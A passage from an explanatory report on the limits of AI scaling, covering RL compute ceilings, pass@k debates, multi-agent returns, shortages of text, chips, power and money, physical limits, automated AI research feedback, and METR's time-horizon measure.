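The researchers then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and removed one component at a time, training each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. This time, nearly all versions approached about the same ceiling and differed mostly in efficiency. For example, going back to the old loss function left *A* about the same and lowered *B* from 2.01 to 1.77. Even the more precise numbers made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the rest of ScaleRL was in place, although they still helped Scout. This is probably because several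 components prevent the same instabilities, so the others can make up for a missing one. Whether a design choice raises the ceiling therefore depends on the rest of the recipe.

The curves also describe performance only on problems like those in training. In runs with small batches, scores on separate tests stopped improving while the pass rate on the 1,000 held-out problems was still rising. So an RL run can plateau on the tasks users care about well before its curve flattens.

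### How pretraining affects the RL ceiling

If larger models have a higher RL ceiling, models pretrained for longer may too. Testing this in language models would require many expensive training runs, so Shen, Li and colleagues used chess in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026). They pretrained small models to predict moves in human games from the website Lichess, then trained the models on examples of reasoning written as sequences of possible moves instead of words, and finally applied RL on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it found every move of the solution.

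Shen's group fitted a sigmoid to each of ten RL runs to estimate its ceiling. The runs used 20-million-parameter models that differed in how much pretraining they had before RL. The estimated ceilings ranged from 0.12 to 0.47. Models with lower pretraining loss mostly had higher ceilings, and a linear fit to that loss explained 90% of the variation. With the same number of parameters, the best-pretrained model would therefore be expected to solve about four times as many puzzles after unlimited RL as the worst-pretrained one.

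Shen and colleagues could not estimate ceilings for their larger models, because those runs ended while the scores were still climbing. They estimated that finding the ceilings would take roughly ten times as much RL compute per run. For these models they instead fitted a straight line, in which each tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same amount to the score. Pretraining loss predicted the height of these lines very well, and models pretrained on more chess games had steeper lines. A test on math problems, using a 1-billion-parameter language model at 14 stages of pretraining, showed the same pattern.

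To test whether their law holds for unseen model sizes, the researchers removed all runs of one size, fitted the law to the rest and predicted the missing ones. The typical error was 0.013 to 0.017 for the three smaller sizes but 0.048 for the largest, with 680 million parameters. Predicting the largest size resembles real forecasting, where the model of interest is bigger than any in the data.

The experiments also suggest that a developer with little compute should use nearly all of it for pretraining, since RL achieves little with a weak model. As the compute budget grew, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model. These models are thousands of times smaller than the leading ones, so the percentages may not carry over. But if RL in larger models also depends on pretraining, a shortage of text would limit RL too, because it would keep developers from raising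 RL's starting point and ceiling.

### Does RL create abilities or make them reliable?

A model that solves a problem on 5% of its attempts before RL and 90% afterwards has become far more useful, but it could solve the problem all along. Some researchers think RL does little more than make correct answers more frequent. If they are right, pretraining determines which problems a model can solve.

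The usual evidence comes from a measure called pass@k. The model makes *k* attempts at each problem, and the problem counts as solved if at least one attempt is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of solving the problem is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

RL can raise a model's average score with one attempt per problem (pass@1) while lowering its score with 256 attempts (pass@256). For example, on a test with two problems, a model might solve one on 30% of attempts and the other on 2% before RL. After RL, it might solve the first on 90% of attempts and never solve the second. Its pass@1 would rise from 16% to 45%. With 256 attempts, the original model would solve both problems almost every time, because even a 2% chance per attempt gives a 99% chance of at least one success. The RL-trained model would still solve only the first, so its pass@256 would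 fall from nearly 100% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues reported this kind of crossover in 2025. According to Shen and colleagues' summary, the original models matched or beat their RL-trained versions when *k* was large, and Yue's group concluded that RL mainly reinforces ways of reasoning that the model already tends to use.

Others replied that RL had not gone on for long enough. *ProRL*, a 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours on a mixture of reasoning tasks. According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, this training uncovered solution strategies beyond the original model's capabilities, and the model rivalled larger ones on some tests. Yuan and colleagues argued that RL can combine skills from pretraining into new ones. Sun and colleagues found sudden breakthroughs on some problems and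 complete failure on others. The much longer ScaleRL runs can't show whether RL adds new capabilities, because their results are average pass rates, which would rise either way.

Chess allows a closer look because researchers can compute the probability that a model assigns to every legal move. Shen's group found that RL raised pass@1 in every run, but pass@16 stayed nearly flat or fell slightly for all but the smallest models, which agrees with the results from Yue's group. If RL only sharpened the model, however, it would raise the probability of moves that were already likely and lower the rest, by the same rule in every position. Shen's group tested such a rule and found that it fit only moderately well, so simple sharpening does not fully explain the changes in individual moves.

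The effect of RL depended on the puzzle's difficulty. On easy puzzles, it mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves, which helps explain why pass@16 barely improved. The models got better at proposing good moves and choosing among them, but they still had trouble with lines of more than five moves.

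Almost any answer has some probability, so a probability that is above zero but below 5% gives someone on Yue's side only weak grounds to say that RL found nothing new. When *k* is large and there are few possible answers, pass@k measures luck as well as skill. For example, a program that picks randomly among the 30 legal moves in a one-move chess puzzle will find the right one at least once in 256 attempts more than 99.9% of the time, even though it can't play chess.

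The distinction also matters less on long tasks. If a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right 5% of the time, it will complete the task about once in ten trillion attempts. If RL raises the success rate at each step to 90%, the model will complete the task about 35% of the time. RL would only have made existing skills more reliable, yet the model could now do something that it could not have done before in any practical number of attempts.

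Flat pass@k curves show that current RL often narrows the range of solutions a model tries, but they don't establish that pretraining alone limits what RL can reach. This suggests that RL will add most where a model already succeeds occasionally, and least where it has almost no chance of earning a first reward.

### The price of RL and of longer thinking

Early increases in RL compute added little to total training compute because developers started from a small base. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 3.75% as much compute for RL as for pretraining. Multiplying that RL compute by ten would raise the total by about a third. A second tenfold increase would multiply the new total by about 3.5. Once RL accounts for most of the total, each further tenfold increase in RL requires nearly ten times as much total compute.

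In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord tried to estimate how much such increases improve performance by comparing two charts that OpenAI had published for o1. Both showed scores on a mathematics competition rising roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, but the line for test-time compute was about twice as steep as the one for RL compute. If those slopes are right, a gain that takes 100 times as much test-time compute would take 10,000 times as much RL compute.

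Ord also pointed out that a model learns little from each attempt in RL. In pretraining it gets feedback on every token, but in RL it may write 10,000 tokens and then receive a single pass or fail, which carries at most one bit of information. If it succeeds on only 1% of attempts, the average falls to 0.08 bits, because failure was almost certain anyway. The same limitation appears in ScaleRL, which discards any problem on which the model's attempts all succeed or all fail, because such a problem gives the training procedure nothing to learn from.

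Bits are a crude measure of what a model learns, though. Much of the information in a web page concerns the author's choice of words, whereas the one bit from an RL attempt records whether the model did the task. The twofold difference in slope may not generalize, because it comes from one model and one competition. A sigmoid is steepest in the middle and shallow at both ends, so the comparison depends on where o1 was on each curve. Shen and colleagues also found that the slope for RL increases with pretraining.

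A developer pays for RL once, but longer thinking costs money every time someone uses the model. For a model with hundreds of millions of users, a very large increase in RL could be cheaper than making every answer ten times longer. Ord's ratio compares how much compute each method needs for a given gain, so it doesn't by itself show which is the better investment.

Improving scores through test-time compute also requires large increases in compute. With 172 times as much compute, the o3 preview's score on ARC-AGI-1 rose by only about 5 points per tenfold increase. Scores might rise this way because problems vary widely in difficulty. For example, a test might have equal numbers of problems that a model solves once in 10 attempts, once in 100, once in 1,000 and once in 10,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts would then bring roughly one more group within reach, so the score would rise by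 about the same amount each time.

The benefit of extra attempts depends on recognising a correct answer among the failures. A program can check a proof written in a formal language or run tests on code. Without such a check, developers often take the most common answer, and extra attempts then help only if that answer is correct. If a model gives the right answer 2% of the time and the same wrong answer 10% of the time, a thousand attempts will make the wrong answer look better supported.

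### Do more agents help?

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Developers can run thousands of agents at once. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 of them had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the mathematics of fluids, in 88 hours. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* suggests that such groups may become another way to improve performance with more compute, as longer reasoning became after o1.

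The futurist Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that adding more agents mainly helps a group finish many problems sooner. It does much less to raise the difficulty of the problems the group can solve, and that gain shrinks very quickly as the group grows.

Naam describes a range of possible returns from adding agents. If returns are linear, twice as many agents achieve twice as much. Under a power law with an exponent of 0.5, doubling the output takes four times as many agents, and with an exponent of 0.1 it takes 1,024 times as many. Logarithmic returns are lower, and returns can be weaker still, with each tenfold increase in agents adding less than the one before. Naam interprets the clearest evidence on larger teams as showing logarithmic returns or worse.

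Naam contrasts this with models of how AI could speed up AI research. In one, doubling the number of AI researchers doubles the number of papers they write, and in another, doubling the research effort makes software improve 2.6 times as fast. He is right that these figures are assumed rather than measured from what larger teams of agents achieve.

One of his own figures comes from OpenAI, where token use per researcher grew 124-fold while the number of experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. If a power law connected the two, its exponent would be about 0.1, near the bottom of his range. But this was not a test of team size. Experiments also need chips, which extra tokens don't supply, and researchers may have used many of the tokens for other work. The number of experiments also doesn't measure how much researchers learned from them.

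Naam's main charts compare the gains observed in experiments with those assumed in the models, first for up to 100 agents and then for up to a billion. The second chart extends the curves ten-millionfold, far beyond what the evidence can support. He also rescales every curve so that the gain from one agent to ten counts as one unit. This makes it easy to see how fast the gains shrink but hides their original size. Naam acknowledges that he has less experimental data than he would like, and he expects to revise his view as more comes in.

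Much also depends on whether the agents can share what they find. Suppose a task requires two discoveries, and each agent has a 10% chance of making each one. A single agent makes both 1% of the time. With ten agents working separately, the chance that at least one makes both is just under 10%. If the ten agents share the first discovery before they look for the second, their chance of success is about 42%.

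Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) found an effect of this kind in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*. They gave groups of agents a shared folder and no fixed roles, and tested them on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar problems. A communicating team did as well as about four times as many independent agents, and its advantage grew with team size. Thirty-three copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken, solved 4.6% of the tasks working independently and 8.0% working as a team.

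This result is evidence against the idea that the returns to independent attempts limit what teams can do. In one case, a team could reliably solve a task that no single agent could solve. But the result doesn't refute Naam, because 33 agents working together still failed on 92% of the tasks. The experiment shows that communication makes extra agents considerably more valuable, but it used far fewer than the thousands or millions of agents that the argument is about.

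Park's group also tested agents on two optimisation problems. Four communicating agents wrote a 1,957-byte program that recognises handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy. The best single agent needed 3,160 bytes, and the smallest previous human solution used 2,461. On a task of packing irregular shapes into a space, a team of four beat both the best of four separate agents and the previous record. Both problems give a clear score at each stage, so an agent can tell immediately whether another agent's idea is worth copying. Park and colleagues found that independent agents may do better when there is no such score or when compute is limited.

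The effect of coordinating several agents also depends on the structure of the task. Kim and Liu (2026) tested 180 arrangements of agents in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*. They reported that coordination greatly improved results on tasks that agents could split into parallel parts, but made them worse on tasks where each step depends on the last.

Using many agents can work well when a task splits into separate parts, as it did in a project by OpenAI, the company PerturbAI and Scripps Research. Thousands of agents each studied the effect of one genetic change on mouse brain cells and searched the literature for explanations. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI unleashed thousands of AI agents to study a Parkinson-like disease* reports that they finished in 32 minutes, while the team estimated that people would need months to a year. In a blind comparison, experts preferred the agents' reports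 to a single agent's 75% of the time. Since the genes could be studied separately, this is mostly the gain in speed and breadth that Naam accepts. Scientists have yet to test the agents' leads.

Earlier results may also understate what teams of AI agents can do, because developers have only recently begun to train models for teamwork. Understanding AI reports that OpenAI trains some models alongside other agents, giving them tools for exchanging messages and rewards for reaching goals together. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* predicts that such training will replace systems in which programmers assign each agent a fixed role. A plateau among agents that never learned to cooperate could therefore be the limit of one method, as it was for models that answered ARC-AGI-1 puzzles without reasoning.

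The Navier–Stokes result doesn't show how quickly the returns from adding agents shrink. A forecaster would need to know whether 100 or 1,000 agents would have solved the problem with the same model and time, and how much further 100,000 would have got.

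## Which inputs could run out, and how far away are the physical limits?

Training, longer reasoning and large groups of agents all use inputs that developers have to buy, build or collect. In November 2026, the expert panel of Stanford's hundred-year study of AI (AI100) concluded that some of these inputs are becoming scarce. The first of its 12 main findings, listed in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026), is that ever more compute and data produced the chief advances in generative AI of the past five years, but that this approach is now "running into data and compute constraints" and the frontier is shifting towards reasoning and test-time compute. Constantin reports that the panel expects further gains to come from better algorithms, longer reasoning and smaller models.

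None of the 12 findings estimates how much text or compute is left. Another Stanford publication, HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), concludes that AI capability "is not plateauing" but accelerating. The two publications can both be right, because capability can keep rising while one input gets scarcer, as long as developers can switch to others.

When an input runs out depends on how fast its use grows as well as on the size of the stock. If use grows by a factor *g* each year and the stock is *K* times current use, use will equal the stock after log *K* / log *g* years. If use grows fivefold a year, a stock ten times larger than expected lasts only 1.4 years longer.

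### Human-written text

Leading companies no longer publish how much text they train on, but the growth in their needs can be roughly estimated from Hoffmann's rule, under which the best amount of text rises with the square root of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At that rate, the text needed would roughly double each year.

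Estimates of the stock of text differ widely. Bengio and colleagues put the high-quality text on the public internet at roughly 10<sup>13</sup> tokens. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that there were about 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> tokens of public human-written text (range 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup>), adjusted for quality and for possible repeated training on the same text. It forecast that developers would use up the stock between 2026 and 2032. The thirtyfold gap between the two central estimates equals only four to five years of growth in training datasets.

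By the 20-tokens-per-parameter rule, a pretraining run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP needs about 18 trillion tokens, which is more than the lower estimate. Developers who have done larger runs have therefore found more text, reused what they had, or spent part of the compute on something else. Stanford HAI found that reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years while training compute kept rising, which suggests the extra compute isn't going mainly into larger models. But this is weak evidence because the leading companies have stopped reporting parameter counts.

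Epoch AI's forecast can't be judged yet, since 2026 is only the early end of its range. But the forecast is hard to reconcile with another of Epoch AI's 2024 studies, which found that a training run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. Under Hoffmann's rule, a run of that size would need over 800 trillion tokens, or 2.7 times Epoch AI's central estimate of the stock. A developer could carry out such a run only by adding images, video or machine-made text, or by using the compute for something other than pretraining.

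Synthetic data, meaning text written by models, is the most obvious substitute, but Stanford HAI reports that it is still not replacing real data in pretraining. RL environments, which are automatically scored tasks for models to practise on, look more promising. Naam notes that in formal mathematics, games and parts of programming, machines can generate unlimited training data and check the answers without waiting for people or the physical world. Tasks such as managing a hospital are much harder to score reliably. The chess experiments in the previous section also suggest that weak pretraining limits what RL can achieve.

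A third option is to get more out of the same text. Cunningham and colleagues cite two opposing views of how far this can go. Ho and colleagues argue that most algorithmic progress has made data more productive, in which case a shortage of text need not stop progress. Beren Millidge argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data, such as better-filtered web pages. Cunningham's group think that filtering pretraining text gives a one-time boost, but that developers can keep producing new tasks for later training, perhaps with help from AI systems. If Millidge is right, some of the measured efficiency gains will end when developers finish cleaning their text.

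### Chips and electric power

The computing capacity of the world's AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, according to another Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues use. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, they take up a larger share of that capacity each year. But in 2024, OpenAI used only about 10% of its research compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments. If its computing capacity grew at the world's rate, raising that share from 10% to 100% would sustain fivefold annual growth in its training runs for another five and a half years. The practical limit would come sooner, because the company would have no chips left for experiments by then.

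In its study of scaling to 2030, Epoch AI identified power and chip supply as the tightest constraints. The training run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP that it forecast by 2030 still looks possible, but only if training compute keeps growing faster than the supply of chips. Starting from 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP at the beginning of 2026, training runs would reach that size in late 2030 with fivefold annual growth, in mid-2031 with fourfold growth, and in 2032 with 3.3-fold growth, which would match the growth in chip supply. The starting point is uncertain because reliable figures for training compute have been scarce since 2024.

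AI data centres have a capacity of 29.6 gigawatts, about the peak demand of New York State, according to the news agency Qazinform's *AI is advancing faster than expected*, which summarizes the AI Index. Running constantly at full capacity, they would use about 0.9% of the world's electricity, which is generated at an average rate of about 3,400 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that leading AI chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year. If chip capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, AI's power use will grow about 2.4-fold a year, and AI would need 30% of the world's present electricity within about four years. Either growth in chip capacity slows around 2030, or electricity supply has to expand much faster than it does now.

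Companies can build their own power plants and spread a training run across several sites, but they still need permission to build. Constantin reports that US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026. Cunningham and colleagues cite *The Economist*'s count of at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled after local opposition in the first three months of the year.

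### Money and researchers

AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, according to Epoch AI data in the same paper, but investors still finance most of their spending. Stanford HAI also describes revenue growth as historically fast and says compute costs are reaching record levels. The AI100 panel wrote that "AI is not yet paying its way", as Constantin reports. How long the money lasts therefore depends largely on investors' expectations, which can change much faster than the supply of chips or power.

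The size of the world economy also limits spending. If the industry spent $500 billion in one year and tripled its spending every year, it would spend $121.5 trillion five years later, about as much as the whole world economy produces today. Cunningham's co-author Basil Halperin describes this as running out of GDP. Falling chip prices delay the problem because each dollar buys more compute, but tripling the budget every year can't continue for long unless AI makes the economy grow much faster.

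Epoch AI estimates that total staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, though the number of researchers may have grown at a different rate. A company with 5,000 staff that grew 2.5-fold a year would employ almost half a million people after five years, and few people have the necessary skills. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models, so a shortage of people would matter even if chips were plentiful. AI systems that can do research are the main way to overcome this shortage.

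### Can more efficient methods replace missing compute?

According to Cunningham and colleagues, the compute required to match GPT-2's pretraining loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. For leading models, Ho and colleagues found a threefold annual gain in pretraining efficiency, and one of them later estimated a tenfold annual gain across all stages of training.

If such gains apply equally at every scale, a developer whose compute stops growing can still make steady progress. Gundlach and colleagues found that they don't. In their estimates, pretraining efficiency improved by 1.5-fold a year for small runs and 2.5-fold for the largest ones, so some methods pay off only with a lot of compute. An appendix to Cunningham's paper illustrates an extreme case with the formula

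*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

where *C* is capability, *A* the quality of the algorithms and *T* the training compute. With *T* fixed at 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles *C* from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising *A* further to 1,000 adds nothing, because there isn't enough compute to make use of the better algorithms.

The real relationship is surely less strict. The appendix also suggests another explanation for Gundlach's result: researchers looked for methods suited to large runs because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that work without more of it. Nobody knows how many such methods exist, and the historical record can't show this because compute grew throughout.

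### How far away are the physical limits?

Most of these shortages could start to limit scaling within about five years at current growth rates, but physical limits are much further away. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) sets aside money, regulation and other human constraints and estimates by how many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) "effective compute" could still grow. Effective compute is the number of operations multiplied by the efficiency of the software using them. Forethought published the estimate as a rough note and expressed limited confidence in its methods.

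Comparing AI training with human learning gives an estimate of how much more efficient software could become. If the brain performs the equivalent of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, it performs about 10<sup>24</sup> in the first 30 years of life. Forethought assumed that a future GPT-6 would take 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP to train, supposing that it would exceed GPT-4 by as much as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2. If such a model were as capable as a person for each operation it performs, matching the brain's learning efficiency would reduce its training compute by a factor of 100,000.

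Forethought then argues that software could learn far more efficiently than the brain. People spend little of their lives in focused study, and most of what they see and hear teaches them little. Evolution also had to build the brain within biological limits, and found its design by blind search. Forethought estimates that removing these limitations would add another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, bringing the total to 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

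Epoch AI estimates that the current type of chip has room for a 200-fold improvement in operations per joule. Thermodynamics sets a limit beyond that. An operation that turns two numbers into one destroys information, because the result isn't enough to recover both inputs. Landauer's principle is that erasing one bit releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules, so one joule is enough for at most about 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> erasures.

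Combining two 8-bit numbers into one erases at least 8 bits. Forethought rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps, which gives a maximum of 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per joule. Current chips perform about 10<sup>13</sup>, so efficiency could improve by about 6.5 orders of magnitude before reaching this limit. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle exceed it.

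The physical limit on chip production is energy. In early 2025, AI used an estimated 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity, and Forethought supposes that this share could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could increase total energy supply another 3,000-fold. Together these give a factor of 300,000, or about 5.5 orders of magnitude, which Forethought rounds down to 5. Capturing all the sun's energy would add another nine orders of magnitude.

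The distances are easier to interpret as years at current rates of progress.

| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude left | Assumed growth per year | Years to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 | 3-fold | 25 |
| Chip efficiency, current type of chip | 2.3 | 1.4-fold | 16 |
| Chip efficiency, up to Landauer's limit | 6.5 | 1.4-fold | 44 |
| Chip production, energy from Earth | 5.5 | 2.4-fold | 15 |

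The rounded figures for software, chip efficiency and production on Earth add up to 23 orders of magnitude. According to Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, three orders of magnitude have recently produced about one GPT generation of progress, such as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. At that ratio, software alone would allow four more such steps and all three sources together would allow between seven and eight, but nobody knows whether the ratio would hold that far.

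The software estimate of 12 orders of magnitude is the largest and the least secure, because it depends on a guess about how much compute a model as capable as a person would need. OpenAI's actual GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, almost certainly used far less than 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP, since the largest runs had only recently passed 10<sup>26</sup>. If 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP were enough for a model of human ability, the gap to the brain would be three orders of magnitude instead of five. Estimates of the brain's own computing power also vary by several orders of magnitude. No measurement supports the further 4 to 10 orders, and the 700-fold gain since GPT-2 amounts to less than three. That gain also comes from reaching an old level of performance with less compute, which may be easier than getting better performance from the same compute.

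The hardware figures are firmer but generous. Ordinary circuits build an 8-bit multiplication out of several hundred small logical steps, most of which erase information. At 500 erasures per operation, the room for improvement falls from 6.5 to 4.8 orders of magnitude, even before counting the energy needed to move data. The solar figure is even more generous. People use energy at a rate of about 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> watts, so 3,000 times as much would be about a third of the sunlight that strikes the Earth. Solar panels that are 20% efficient and cover 1% of the Earth's surface, an area larger than the European Union, would supply only about nine times current use. That would leave roughly three orders of magnitude for chip production.

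Many orders of magnitude would remain even after all these reductions. Physical limits therefore don't explain a slowdown this decade, though they rule out another century of growth at the current pace.

### Does automated AI research move the limits?

AI systems could relieve the shortage of researchers and find methods that need less text or compute, but they can't change how much sunlight reaches the Earth or the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes the hypothesis that fully automated AI research would start a runaway process, in which each system quickly develops a better one. If that happened, the 25 years that the table gives for reaching the software limit could shrink to a few.

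Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong the feedback would have to be. Better algorithms produce more capable AI, and more capable AI speeds up the search for better algorithms. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up even when the number of researchers and the amount of compute stay fixed. This requires the product of three quantities to exceed 1:

(return to research) × (gain in research effort from capability) × (gain in capability from better algorithms) > 1

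The return to research compares the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research effort. Cunningham's group assume both have grown roughly threefold a year, so the return is about 1. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and the data suggest a value of about 6.5 for the last term. The middle term must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, meaning each additional ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic's research would have to go about 15% faster with the newer model.

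To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham's group used the 16-point rise from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff reported that a recent model made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to 9% per point, which is below the threshold even though the group thinks the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

Naam argued in a September 2026 essay that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, while the estimate by Cunningham's group implies that it would need to be less than twice as strong. Under the group's formula, different assumptions about the gain in productivity can account for much of a gap this size.

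| Assumed gain over 16 ECI points | Gain per point | Value of the product | Times stronger it must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research 4 times as productive | 9.1% | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| Research 2 times as productive | 4.4% | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| Staff 4 times as productive, with staff a third of research input | 2.9% | 0.19 | 5.3 |
| Research 1.4 times as productive | 2.1% | 0.14 | 7.3 |

The values 1.4 and 2 are the ends of the range that technical workers reported in a 2026 survey by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The third row accounts for the time that faster staff still spend waiting for experiments to run. Naam's range is therefore plausible if people overestimate how much AI helps them, or if chips limit research more than staff do.

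Naam also points to OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, its models succeeded without human help 86% of the time. The task length at which they succeeded 80% of the time was about 15 minutes, and it had hardly changed by July 2026. On METR's benchmark of programming tasks, Claude Mythos Preview had the same success rate at a task length of three hours. Naam acknowledges that the tasks differ. The two measures also define success differently, since a researcher may step in to save time when the model would have finished correctly alone. Still, a model that needs help with short research tasks is far from able to run a research programme by itself.

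*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a November 2026 essay, summarizes a METR report that found that Anthropic's progress accelerated in late 2025 and that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The report relies on Anthropic's internal capability index and on data that outsiders can't check. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from failing at four-digit addition in 2023 to solving a famous open problem in 2026. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reply to such optimism that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, and that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

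Past averages may not predict the next few years well, because the strength of the feedback is changing. Cunningham and colleagues expect each ECI point to add more to research now than it did for early models, which were almost useless to researchers. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI rose a hundredfold in six months. In a note on the paper, METR (2026) calls the calibration very loose and concludes that a long and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out.

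An acceleration could also begin and then stop at a limit. If two processes each account for half the cost of training and AI systems learn to improve only one, they can cut the total cost by at most half. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, and some of those improvements have low limits. For example, a program that already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed can become at most twice as fast.

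The time needed to build each new system is another limit. If the first generation takes 12 months, the next 6, the next 3 and so on, any number of generations fits into two years, and capability can in theory grow without bound in that time. If every generation takes at least one month, at most 12 fit into a year, however capable the systems become. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) proves more generally that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the time per generation rapidly approaches zero. Pretraining a leading model currently takes weeks or months, and making it much faster would require far more chips or far more efficient methods.

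## Can a growth curve show where it will level off?

Estimates of the remaining text, chips and power can show when an input may become scarce, but not how capable systems will be by then. Many forecasters therefore extend a curve of past capability. The best-known curve plots the time horizons of leading models against their release dates. These horizons have grown roughly exponentially since 2019, and researchers disagree about whether the data show any sign of a plateau.

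### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, a METR study. METR pays skilled professionals to carry out tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful times. Models then attempt the same tasks, a program scores the results, and METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

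*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>β</sup>)

Here *p* is the probability that the model completes a task that takes a person time *t*. The 50% time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which *p* is one half. The exponent β sets how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 60 minutes and β = 1, a model completes 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

A two-hour horizon means that a model is expected to succeed on about half of the tasks that take people two hours. The model usually finishes much faster than people do, and its chance of success varies from task to task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon and always failed on another third.

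METR then plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, which corresponds to exponential growth. In the 2025 study, the horizon doubled every seven months. Kwa's group predicted that within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take a person a month. Growing from the best model's horizon at the time, about one hour, to a working month of about 167 hours would take 7.4 doublings, or a little over four years at that rate.

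METR (2026) puts the usual error in individual values at a factor of about two in either direction, and more for the best models. *How to game the METR plot* (2025) points out that only 14 tasks lay in the range that mattered most for leading models at the time, so one or two extra successes could raise a horizon noticeably. The problem gets worse when a model solves some of the hardest tasks, because too few remain to show where it fails. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR now warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks.

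Some errors affect the trend as well as individual values. METR (2026) found that its fitting procedure had made the curves slightly too shallow, which tended to raise the horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones. Growth therefore looked somewhat faster than it was until METR corrected the error in March 2026.

The measure also covers a narrow kind of work. METR found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are unrealistic because they involve no other people and a program can score them all. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argues that a 50% success rate is little evidence of reliability. These objections mostly concern what a horizon of a given length means for real work. Even if they are correct, horizons on tasks of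 this kind could still level off or keep rising.

### Why early growth reveals little about the ceiling

The simplest model of growth towards a ceiling is the logistic equation:

d*h*/d*t* = *r* × *h* × (1 − *h*/*K*)

*K* is the ceiling, and *r* is the proportional growth rate when *h* is far below *K*. As *h* rises, the term in brackets shrinks and proportional growth slows. Suppose *h* is now 1. The proportional growth rate is 99% of *r* if the ceiling is 100, and 99.9% of *r* if the ceiling is 1,000. A tenfold difference in the ceiling therefore changes the rate by less than 1% of *r*, and a forecaster doesn't know *r* exactly.

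The following table shows how long the two curves stay close if both start at 1 and *r* is set so that the value would double each period without a ceiling.

| Periods | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 24 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 | 56 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 91 |

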